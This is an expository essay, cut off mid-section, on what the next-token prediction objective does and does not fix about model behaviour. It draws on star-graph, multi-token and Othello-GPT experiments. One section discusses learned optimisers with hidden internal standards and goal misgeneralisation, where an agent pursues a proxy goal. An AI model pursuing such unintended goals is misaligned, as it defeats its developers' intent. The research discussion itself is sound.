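# What a next-token prediction objective implies about learned behaviour in models used outside text

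## What next-token prediction is, and what its loss leaves open

Next-token prediction is a method of training neural networks on recorded sequences. The network reads the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the item that did come next. Most large language models begin their training this way. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951 on the statistical structure of language.

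Researchers have applied the same objective to sequences other than text, including board-game moves, planetary positions, robot actions, images and video. In all of these settings, people draw conclusions about the model from its objective. Some argue that a network that only learned to predict the next item cannot plan or understand anything, while others argue that it must have understood a great deal to predict so well. Both arguments depend on what the objective fixes mathematically, which is less than one might expect.

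### How data become tokens

A token is one item from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In text, it is usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A tokeniser converts raw data into tokens, and designers have a lot of freedom in choosing one. For a board game, they can give each square its own token, so that a recorded game becomes a list of squares.

Gato, a DeepMind system that plays Atari games, captions images and moves a robot arm with a single network, needed several schemes for turning data into tokens. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, split text into subwords from a list of 32,000 and wrote button presses as whole numbers below 1,024. For joint angles and motor torques, they squashed any reading outside the range from −1 to 1 into that range, divided the range into 1,024 equal bins, and added 32,000 to the bin number so that it would not overlap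 with the text tokens. A reading of 0.3 falls into bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, and differences between readings in the same bin are lost before training starts.

Images can be given to a model with or without a fixed list of tokens. Gato receives them as squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square directly into a set of numbers, without a fixed list. This works because Gato never has to output an image. A model that generates images by next-token prediction needs a list. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used each pixel's red, green and blue values as separate tokens, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels became 3,072 tokens. For larger pictures, they used another network to compress 64 by 64 pixels into 256 codes from a codebook of 4,096. Sixteen frames of video encoded in the same way make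 a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

### The network and the loss

The usual network is a decoder-only transformer, a design that has changed very little across the major language models, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into every position, using weights that the network computes from the vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the network cannot use the token it is meant to predict. After the last layer, the network computes a score for each vocabulary item and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Gato's transformer has 24 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

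Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that occurred:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x_i for the token at position i, and m_i for the loss mask, which is 1 where a token counts towards the loss and 0 where it does not. N is the number of tokens that count. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. The loss at a position is 0.693 nats if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, 4.605 nats if it gave a probability of 0.01, and zero if it gave a probability of 1.

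The loss mask, which determines which tokens count toward the loss, matters more outside text than within it. Gato's loss counts text and the agent's own recorded actions, but leaves out images and other observations. Gato was therefore trained on next-token prediction without ever having to predict what its camera would show next, so we can't conclude from the training objective that a model like this must have learned how its surroundings change.

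### Training, generation and post-training

During training, the network always reads the recorded prefix, even where its own predictions differed from it. This is called teacher forcing. Because the whole recording exists beforehand, the network can compute its predictions for all positions in parallel.

In use, the model samples a token from its output probabilities instead of taking it from a recording, appends it to the sequence and runs again. This is called autoregressive generation. On a robot, Gato first receives a prompt, such as a demonstration of the task, and then the current observation. It generates the tokens for one action, and software converts them back into motor commands. The robot moves, a new observation is added to the sequence, and the cycle repeats.

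*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) warns against treating training and generation as one phase. Errors can build up during generation even when the predictor is accurate, and on some planning tasks teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate predictor at all. The paper also sets out the standard defence of next-token prediction. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can therefore represent any distribution over sequences, including the games of a player who plans twenty moves ahead, but this does not guarantee that training will find that predictor.

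Pretraining is the first large prediction stage, and the post-training that follows takes two main forms. In the first, developers continue with the same loss on a narrower set of examples, often masking out the user's part of a conversation. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model generates whole outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of outputs that scored well. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) formulates reinforcement learning for a language model with the prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and the network as a policy that maximises expected reward. This objective doesn't include a recorded next token, though the model still emits one token at a time.

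### What the minimum looks like

Take one prefix c. Write q(x | c) for the true probability that token x follows it in whatever process produced the data, and p(x | c) for the model's probability. The expected loss at that prefix splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x|c)\log p(x|c) \;=\; -\sum_x q(x|c)\log q(x|c) \;+\; \sum_x q(x|c)\log\frac{q(x|c)}{p(x|c)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the data at c, which training cannot change because it does not depend on p. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and equals zero only when p and q agree on every token. The full loss averages this sum over prefixes, weighted by how often each occurs. The lowest possible loss is therefore the data's average conditional entropy, and a model reaches it only by giving the true conditional distribution on every prefix that occurs and where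 the mask includes the next token in the loss.

Suppose an expert driver turns left at a certain junction 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. The lowest possible loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats. A predictor that gives each turn 50% has a loss of 0.693 nats, and the gap of 0.082 is its divergence from the expert. A predictor that gives left 99% favours the more common turn but has a much higher loss, 1.389 nats. If actions are sampled from a model at the minimum loss, it turns right on 30% of its visits, whether or not right is the better turn.

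The floor also depends on what the prefix contains. If the driver turns left for the harbour and right for the airport, and the destination appears earlier in the sequence, the entropy at the junction drops to zero. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general fact that the minimum loss at each position is a property of the dataset alone and falls as the available context grows.

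Nobody knows the entropy of real data, but one can estimate it from the level at which the loss flattens out as models grow. Henighan and colleagues did this for images of 8 by 8 pixels and got about 3.12 nats per token, or roughly 600 nats per image. Their billion-parameter models came within a few nats per image of that estimate. The estimate relies on a fitted curve and on the assumption that an infinitely large transformer could match the data exactly, so the models are nearly perfect only if the fit and the assumption are right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss leads to models whose output a test with limited computing power cannot distinguish from the data.

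### Prefixes that never occur

All of this applies only to prefixes that occur. The loss is an average weighted by prefix frequency, so the model's output after a prefix with frequency zero has no effect on the loss.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a very small language. Each string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it follows two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They trained a transformer on such strings, then gave it eight-token prompts that broke the ordering rule and checked whether the completions still made the counts match. The counts matched in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero for an untrained network. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples and one on poisoned ones. All three trained models reached the same minimal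 test loss, but their scores on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely.

So the 43.7% came from something other than the loss. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to adopt one kind of rule when the data allow several. The two extra models show that equally good solutions with other behaviour exist, but not that ordinary training would reach one.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for prefixes that are rare but have nonzero probability. This version matters because real datasets may be so large that hardly any prefix has a probability of exactly zero. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take a particular kind of data distribution that has this ability and change the answers only on long prompts that almost never occur. The resulting distribution lacks the ability, but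 its divergence from the original can be made as small as one likes.

### The lamp and the gripper

This can happen in ordinary robot data. Suppose a sensor in a robot's gripper lights a lamp whenever an object is between the fingers. An expert operates the robot and closes the gripper on every object, while a camera records both the lamp and the fingers. A network trained on this log could learn either the rule "close when the lamp is lit" or the rule "close when an object is between the fingers". Both rules give the same output at every recorded moment, so they have exactly the same loss, and collecting more data under the same conditions will not distinguish them. If the bulb burnt out, the object rule would still close the gripper on an object, but the lamp rule would leave it open.

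Different data would give the two rules different losses. Suppose both rules give 99% probability to the action they recommend, and one recorded moment in a thousand shows an object under a dead bulb. At that moment the lamp rule has a loss of 4.605 nats and the object rule has a loss of 0.010. This makes the lamp rule's average loss higher by about 0.0046 nats, a difference that is easy to miss on a training curve.

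de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a close relative of this case. A network learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible, with an indicator that comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can fit the recordings well by braking when the indicator is on, and on the road it then fails to brake for pedestrians. Their experiments bear the worry out. In the Atari game Pong they printed the player's previous action on the screen and trained one network with this extra information and one without. The network with the extra information had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations and earned less reward when it played.

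*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) states the brake-light problem as a difference between two probabilities. The first is the probability that a driver is braking when we see the brake light on, which is very high. The second is the probability that the driver is braking after somebody switches the light on by hand, which is the driver's ordinary, low rate of braking. Next-token training on recordings fits the first probability, but a model that acts in the world often needs the second.

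### The computation inside, and imperfect models

The model affects the loss only through its output probabilities. Two networks with identical outputs therefore have the same loss, even if one looks up memorised frequencies in an enormous table and the other computes where the object is.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether such differences matter in practice. They used artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they could tell when a model was close to the lowest possible loss. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better on later classification tasks, and so did models trained for longer after the loss stopped falling. They also fitted a linear predictor, called a probe, to the networks' internal activations. It did better than a linear predictor given the true probabilities, so the activations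 held useful information in a more accessible form than a perfect output would. Their networks filled in blanks rather than predicting the next token, but the loss decomposes in the same way and the argument carries over.

Because data and parameters are finite, no large model reaches the minimum loss. A remaining average divergence of 0.001 nats could mean a tiny error at every prefix, or an error of one nat at one prefix in a thousand and none elsewhere. A robot would behave very differently in these two cases. Small reductions in loss can also matter. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify pictures, and larger generators kept making better classifiers even where the generative loss had almost levelled off.

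### Four senses of "next-token predictor"

The phrase "next-token predictor" can refer to the loss that trained a model, the format of its output, the process inside it, or its goal. Arguments about what such models can do often shift between these meanings.

A model's output format does not reliably show which loss it was trained on. The retrained image classifiers just mentioned got most of their training from a next-token loss but now output a category. A language model after reinforcement learning still outputs one token at a time, although its latest training involved no recorded next token. A LessWrong post, *next token prediction is a misleading term*, goes further and claims that after reinforcement learning the model is not trying to predict any particular token. That may be right, but reinforcement learning started from the pretrained weights, and one has to measure how much of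 the earlier behaviour survives.

The internal process is whatever computation turns the prefix into probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites work by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts the end of a line of text, which is literally a next-token task. The researchers found that the network tracks its position in the line along a helix-shaped curve in six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. This is one behaviour in one model, so it is weak evidence about other networks, but nobody could have inferred the mechanism from the loss.

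The same essay also compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The comparison shows that a training criterion need not become the model's goal, but it does not show what goal, if any, the model has instead.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that post-training changes what a language model is for, just as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it for play. This argument from function is persuasive for chatbots but weaker for a model with no post-training. For such a model, they rely instead on the structure the network has learned, which is a claim about internal process. A function in this sense also depends on what the designers want. The maker of a robot policy may want it to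 stack blocks, and its loss may measure only how well it matches an operator's recorded movements, without the network representing either aim.

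## The arguments from the objective to what a model can do

People draw very different conclusions from the training objective. Some conclude that a next-token predictor cannot reason, and others that it must have modelled whatever produced its data. Still others use the objective to forecast particular mistakes or to say what goal the model has. The loss determines only the best output probabilities for prefixes that occur in the data, so each of these arguments needs at least one further premise, which is usually its weak point. Most of the work below is about language models, but its premises rarely depend on the tokens being words, so the same arguments apply to a network that predicts board moves or motor commands.

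### "Only a next-token predictor"

The deflationary argument has two premises. The first is that developers train a language model to predict the next token, and predicting tokens is all the model does in use. The second is that reasoning and understanding are more than prediction. The conclusion is that the model neither reasons nor understands. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the "just a next-token predictor" view as popular among AI modellers. They point out that if it is right, it is hard to see why language models might pose an existential threat, or how anyone could blame the models for biased output.

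*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes language models as stitching together word sequences without reference to meaning. This doesn't follow from next-token prediction alone, since a model that predicts tokens could in principle be sensitive to meaning.

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London and DeepMind, holds a more careful version. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) he calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. He also accepts that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen, so he does not draw the conclusion above. He is cautious about words such as "knows" and "believes". A bare language model cannot check a sentence against the world, and he thinks it is misleading to use these words for it as we do for people. He accepts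 that the question changes when the model is part of a larger system, such as a robot with cameras.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the cruder argument a "redescription fallacy". Its proponents infer that a system lacks some capacity because a less flattering description of it is also true. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. A critic would have to show that nothing fitting the description "next-token predictor" could have the capacity. I think this reply succeeds, but it only removes a bad reason for doubt, and anyone who says that a particular model reasons still has to produce evidence.

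Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point by asking where the reduction should stop. A language model is also "just" multiplying arrays of numbers, yet nobody thinks this description settles what it can do. They compare the next-token view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which genes are the only units that natural selection acts on. Biologists found that this view left out too much, because genes have to work together in a genome and an organism's development also depends on its surroundings. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that, in the same way, emitting tokens one at a time explains how a model assembles a paragraph but not what it has learned about how the parts fit together.

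Their simplest example is a pair of models, one trained on baseball questions and the other on baking advice. The phrase "next-token prediction" describes both, so it cannot explain why only one of them can tell you how to whisk an egg. A deflationist could answer that the training data explain the difference. If so, the objective alone explains little, but it remains open whether the network learned general structure or a large stock of associations. They point to attention, which makes many earlier tokens available for each prediction, but this is weak evidence because a network may use those tokens poorly.

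Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the deflationary argument confuses levels of optimisation. Companies design the learning algorithm, the algorithm shapes the network by training it to predict, and the network does whatever it learned to do. He compares this with evolution, which produced a brain that, according to a theory called predictive coding, learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If learning by prediction ruled out thought, it would rule it out in people too. The strength of the parallel depends on how well predictive coding describes the brain, and Alexander calls the analogy close but inexact.

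Another common reply is that the first premise is out of date because current language models also go through reinforcement learning. Like the argument from changed function, this reply does not apply to a network trained only on recorded games or orbits.

### Predicting well as modelling the source

The expansive argument, by contrast, concludes that training produces models of whatever generated the tokens. Tokens depend on the state of their source, so an accurate predictor must carry information about that state, and training produces accurate predictors. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. His best-known example is a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page. He argues that a model must have followed the plot to predict the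 name. Alexander says that the inside of a language model probably looks like a world model. His point about levels doesn't establish this, so he also relies on the expansive argument.

Part of the argument is sound. If two states of the source lead to different continuations, a perfect predictor has to tell apart the prefixes that reveal them. It doesn't have to represent anything else about the state, and it can use a proxy, like the network that relied on the lamp instead of the gripper. Researchers have found that some networks trained on game moves encode the whole board, but only by examining the networks' internals.

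The premise about training is weaker. Suppose the detective novel has eight suspects and 100,000 tokens. A model that guesses evenly among the suspects has a loss of 2.08 nats on the culprit's name, which adds about 0.00002 nats to its average loss over the book. Following the plot would also lower the loss on other tokens, so the real incentive is larger. But the loss gives a token that requires a lot of reasoning the same weight as a comma. Whether training produces this reasoning is an empirical question, and a small experiment on graphs has become the standard test of it.

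### The star-graph experiment

Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted a task that requires looking ahead but is otherwise very easy. In their star graph, several chains of nodes extend from a central node. The model receives the graph as a shuffled list of edges, followed by the central node and the last node of one chain, and must output the path between them. The nodes carry random numbers, so the model cannot memorise one graph and has to learn a general method.

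The path is easy to find backwards from the goal. Only one edge leads into the goal, so one can follow the branch back to the centre and write the path down in reverse. Going outwards from the centre, the only real decision is the first step.

Take a graph with five branches and the correct path 7, 31, 4, 58, 90, where 7 is the centre and 90 is the goal. Under teacher forcing, training proceeds like this:

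1. The model has to predict 31 from the edge list, the centre and the goal. Five nodes are adjacent to the centre, and only the far end of each branch shows which one is right.
2. The model then has to predict 4, but the recorded 31 is now part of its input. It can find the edge that starts at 31 and copy the node at the other end. The same trick gives 58 after 4, and the prompt already contains 90.
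3. The network learns this copying rule quickly because it is simple. From then on the later nodes have almost no loss, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning.
4. Only the first node is left to teach the network to trace the branch backwards. To get it right, the network has to carry out three backward steps correctly, and getting two of them right earns nothing. If it had ten candidate operations for each step, there would be 1,000 combinations and only one that worked.

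Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. More data of the same kind would not remove the cheat, because the rule fits every example. When the model is used, it has no recorded path to copy from, so it picks a branch at random and follows it to the end.

They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, GPT-2 large (a larger, pretrained transformer), and Mamba (which has a different architecture). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new graphs with five branches, where guessing would get 20%.

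| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard teacher forcing | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| First node only | – | 18.9 | – |
| Path written in reverse | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Recorded path hidden from the input | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

To check that the networks had learned to copy, the researchers forced them onto a randomly chosen first node. The networks then followed that branch correctly at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the first node alone also failed, which fits the claim that this token is hard to learn on its own.

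The reversed-path result is the most informative one for arguments from the objective. Reversing the order of the output tokens raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect, while the loss, the networks and the graphs stayed the same.

The decisive error here comes at the first step, whereas in Yann LeCun's argument small errors accumulate over a long output. This failure is also easy to miss in the usual measures. A network that guesses evenly among five branches and then copies perfectly averages a loss of only 0.32 nats per node on a five-node path. Given the recorded prefix at each step, it would predict 84% of the nodes correctly, but generating on its own, it would get 20% of the paths right.

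The star graph shows that standard training can produce a model that falls well short of a perfect predictor, even on a small task. This is consistent with the claim that a perfect predictor would have to work out the path.

### Training on more than the next token

The last row of the table comes from teacherless training. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the recorded path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the network had to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. GPT-2 large then solved the task, and it learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working backwards from the goal. Without the shortcut, the two networks trained from scratch could not fit even their training data.

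Multi-token prediction is a gentler change. The network reads the recorded prefix as usual, but it has several output layers, or heads, and each one predicts a token further ahead. With k heads, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta,m}(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where T is the length of the sequence and p with subscript m is the probability from head m. With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token prediction. With k = 2, the network at the central node also has to predict the second node of the branch, and it cannot copy this from the first because the first is still hidden.

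In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a network with a second head, trained to predict one extra token, reached 100% accuracy on graphs with two branches of five nodes after 500,000 training examples. The next-token network stayed at 50% at every data size they tried. In use, both networks produced one token at a time from the first head, so their output had the same format.

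They also tried binary trees, where every node on the path forks, so copying no longer works. Next-token training then began to learn the task and improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its advantage can't come only from preventing copying. Their explanation is based on a two-layer network on a tiny star graph. The second prediction head gives the first layer its own training signal, from which that layer learns to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the edge that leads into the goal and read off the node before the goal. The proof covers only this simplified network, though they saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

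The gains vary a lot between tasks. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% with seven heads. On a logic task where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. But *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several multi-token methods made next-token prediction significantly worse. The paper's own method, which also trains the network to predict its next internal state, solved the star graphs almost perfectly.

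### How far the star-graph result reaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects story-writing, where an author has to decide on the resolution before writing the conflict that leads to it. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the problem arises in ordinary text.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the wider claim. Frydenlund kept next-token prediction and teacher forcing but made small changes to the task. In one version, the query named a random node on the correct branch instead of always naming the last one. When that node was close to the centre, the model had only a short path to trace back, so the training data included easy versions of the hard step. Small transformers could then learn the task on small graphs, even though copying was still possible. Training on graphs of mixed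 sizes also worked. Frydenlund concludes that copying is not the only obstacle, and that models fail at the original task because it gives them no way to learn the backward search in parts.

His networks failed as the graphs grew, and only 3 of 20 runs succeeded in a setup closer to the original. I think this shows that next-token training can learn the search, but I doubt that it does so reliably. His result does rule out the claim that no next-token training could learn this task.

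*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the original result. The researchers removed the graph from the prompt. They trained a transformer on the edges of one huge star graph until it had memorised them, and on the correct first steps towards 75% of the branch ends. They then asked it for the first step towards branch ends it had never seen as goals. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy was far above chance and in some cases reached 100%. The earlier models had failed to learn this same first step, and in these runs the path-finding loss counted only the first node.

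The reason seems to be how the network stored the edges. It gave nodes on the same branch similar internal vectors, so it could find the right first step by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector was most similar to the goal's. This geometric arrangement appeared even after training on edges alone. A lookup table of neighbouring pairs would have fit the edges equally well, and on tiny graphs one formed in 2 training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100.

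This is good evidence for the expansive argument's conclusion, but it counts against its reasoning. The network represented the graph's overall shape from purely local examples, which is more than the prediction task required. A lookup table could have fitted the same edges, so the demand for accurate prediction doesn't explain the result. Something in these networks' inductive bias does, but the paper leaves open what that is in transformers.

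### Forecasting errors from the objective and the data

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes a more modest argument. Because language models learned to predict internet text, they should be biased towards probable text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. The paper predicts lower accuracy when the task is rare, when the correct output is improbable and, to a lesser extent, when the input is improbable.

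"Embers of Autoregression" tested its forecasts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with tasks that have a single correct answer. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

Suppose, for example, that a network's imperfect reading of the coded letters favours the right word over a similar one by 3 to 1, but the wrong word is ten times as common in that position in ordinary text. If the network combines the two kinds of evidence, it will favour the wrong word by 10 to 3. A perfect decoder would not make this error, because it could identify the word from the coded letters alone. The forecast therefore depends on the model being imperfect as well as on the objective. With that premise added,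 this argument is the best supported in this section, because researchers can use it to predict specific errors and then check for them. By the same reasoning, a robot policy should do better on movements that operators recorded often.

The cipher test can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because a learner with a different loss might also do better on common sentences. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the objective and kept the data the same. In one of their tasks, the model learns a hidden family tree from examples and has to produce new triples of two siblings followed by their parent. The efficient method is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. A next-token learner can instead predict the parent by looking up which one the two visible siblings share, so it never learns to choose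 the parent in advance and has to learn which siblings go together pair by pair. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent–child links but about 250,000 ordered sibling pairs.

The researchers scored the models by the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. On this task and a related one, training a two-billion-parameter model partly on the teacherless objective raised the score nearly fivefold. The next-token models mostly failed by repeating training examples. Unlike the models on the star graph, they did learn something, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data. On real summarisation tasks, the gain in diversity was slight and did not appear in smaller models.

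McCoy and colleagues link failure to tasks that are rare in training. But the star-graph networks failed on the same kind of graph that made up their training set, so how often a task appears in training doesn't fully predict where next-token training will fail.

### What reinforcement learning changes

If these errors come from next-token training, later reinforcement learning might remove them. McCoy and colleagues tested this in a 2024 follow-up on o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the task and answer were probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. This result shows that the tendency can survive reinforcement learning, but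 o1 is now two years old, so we can't tell from it how strong the tendency is in current models.

One theoretical result suggests that the break between the two stages may be less sharp than it looks. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a task in which the model multiplies a list of plus and minus ones. Some training examples give only the answer, and others work it out step by step. The analysis uses a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers, a reward selects some of them, and the model trains on those. In the first round, this is ordinary next-token prediction on the same two kinds of example in different proportions. The result covers only one setting and one algorithm, but it shows that training described as reinforcement learning can still be next-token prediction.

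Reinforcement learning can also give a model feedback on sequences that nobody recorded, because the model explores. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that models trained on recorded examples of planning learn accidental associations between tokens, and that reinforcement learning does better mainly because of this exploration. However, the basic version of reinforcement learning makes the model's outputs less varied.

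This may not fix a model that has already learned to cheat on the star graph. Such a model picks the right branch one time in five, so it would sometimes be rewarded for a correct path. But the reward would depend almost entirely on the first node, and GPT-2 large could not learn to predict that node even when every training example contained the correct answer. *Q♯* (2025) tested several post-training methods on this problem and found that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, consistently made the model's policy collapse.

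### From the training objective to a goal

The last argument is that low prediction loss must be a network's goal, because training selected the network for it. This assumes that a network adopts its training criterion as its own goal. Some who accept the argument find it reassuring, because a system whose only goal is to predict text sounds harmless. Others worry that such a system would try to make the world easier to predict.

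Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) questioned this assumption in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a network that has learned to search through options and rank them by an internal standard. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well on the training objective, but does not check the internal standard directly. If two standards lead to the same behaviour on the training data, training does not select between them. The argument is theoretical and applies only to networks that contain such a search, and many networks may have no internal goal at all.

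In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

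This has the same structure as the lamp and the gripper, since "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward throughout training. Even on levels with a moved coin, we observe only the agent's behaviour, so it may represent the end of the level as something to reach, or it may just have a strong habit of moving right.

CoinRun agents learn from rewards, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about next-token predictors, but the same logic applies to them. Training uses the loss to adjust a predictor's parameters, and in ordinary use nobody computes the loss. The network could have learned to continue sequences without representing its own accuracy as something to improve. Training still limits what it could have learned, since any goal that often led to bad predictions on the training data would have raised the loss.

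The same caution applies to people who reject the prediction argument because current models also go through reinforcement learning. If they conclude that the model's goal must now be reward, they are still inferring a goal from a training objective, and that inference failed in CoinRun.

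## Othello: features the next move does not need

We can most easily check whether good prediction leads a network to model the source of its tokens when that source is small and fully known, as it is in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour. The rules are short, but there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

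In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) represented each Othello game as a list of the squares played. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The tokens do not show which player moved, and nothing in the input indicates that two squares are neighbours or that there is a board at all. The team trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters, on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. They trained a second copy on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

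In the random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the network gets the lowest loss by spreading probability evenly over the legal moves. Strategy doesn't help, and the network only needs the set of legal moves at each position.

On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate on unfamiliar games was still 0.02%.

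### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, got only 1.7% wrong.

However, a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, not the network, worked out the board. One control counts against this. An untrained network also carries some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to one.

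In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75.0% for linear probes trained with black and white labels. The colour probes did worse because a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns, and no linear function can combine the label with the turn to recover the colour.

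A predictor can reach some of this accuracy without tracking which discs change colour when captured. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built one that uses which player last placed a disc on each square and how long ago. With the black and white labels, it got 80% of squares right, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT got 74%, so that probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks captures. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the predictor got 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the probe recovered about 92% of what the predictor missed.

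Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

### Changing the board inside the network

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but this information could have no effect on the predicted moves. Researchers test for an effect with an intervention. They alter the activations to encode a different board, leave the list of moves unchanged, and check whether the predictions change to match the new board. If they do, the predictions depend on the encoded board.

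Li and colleagues picked one square at a time and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with those moves and counted the wrong moves and the missing ones.

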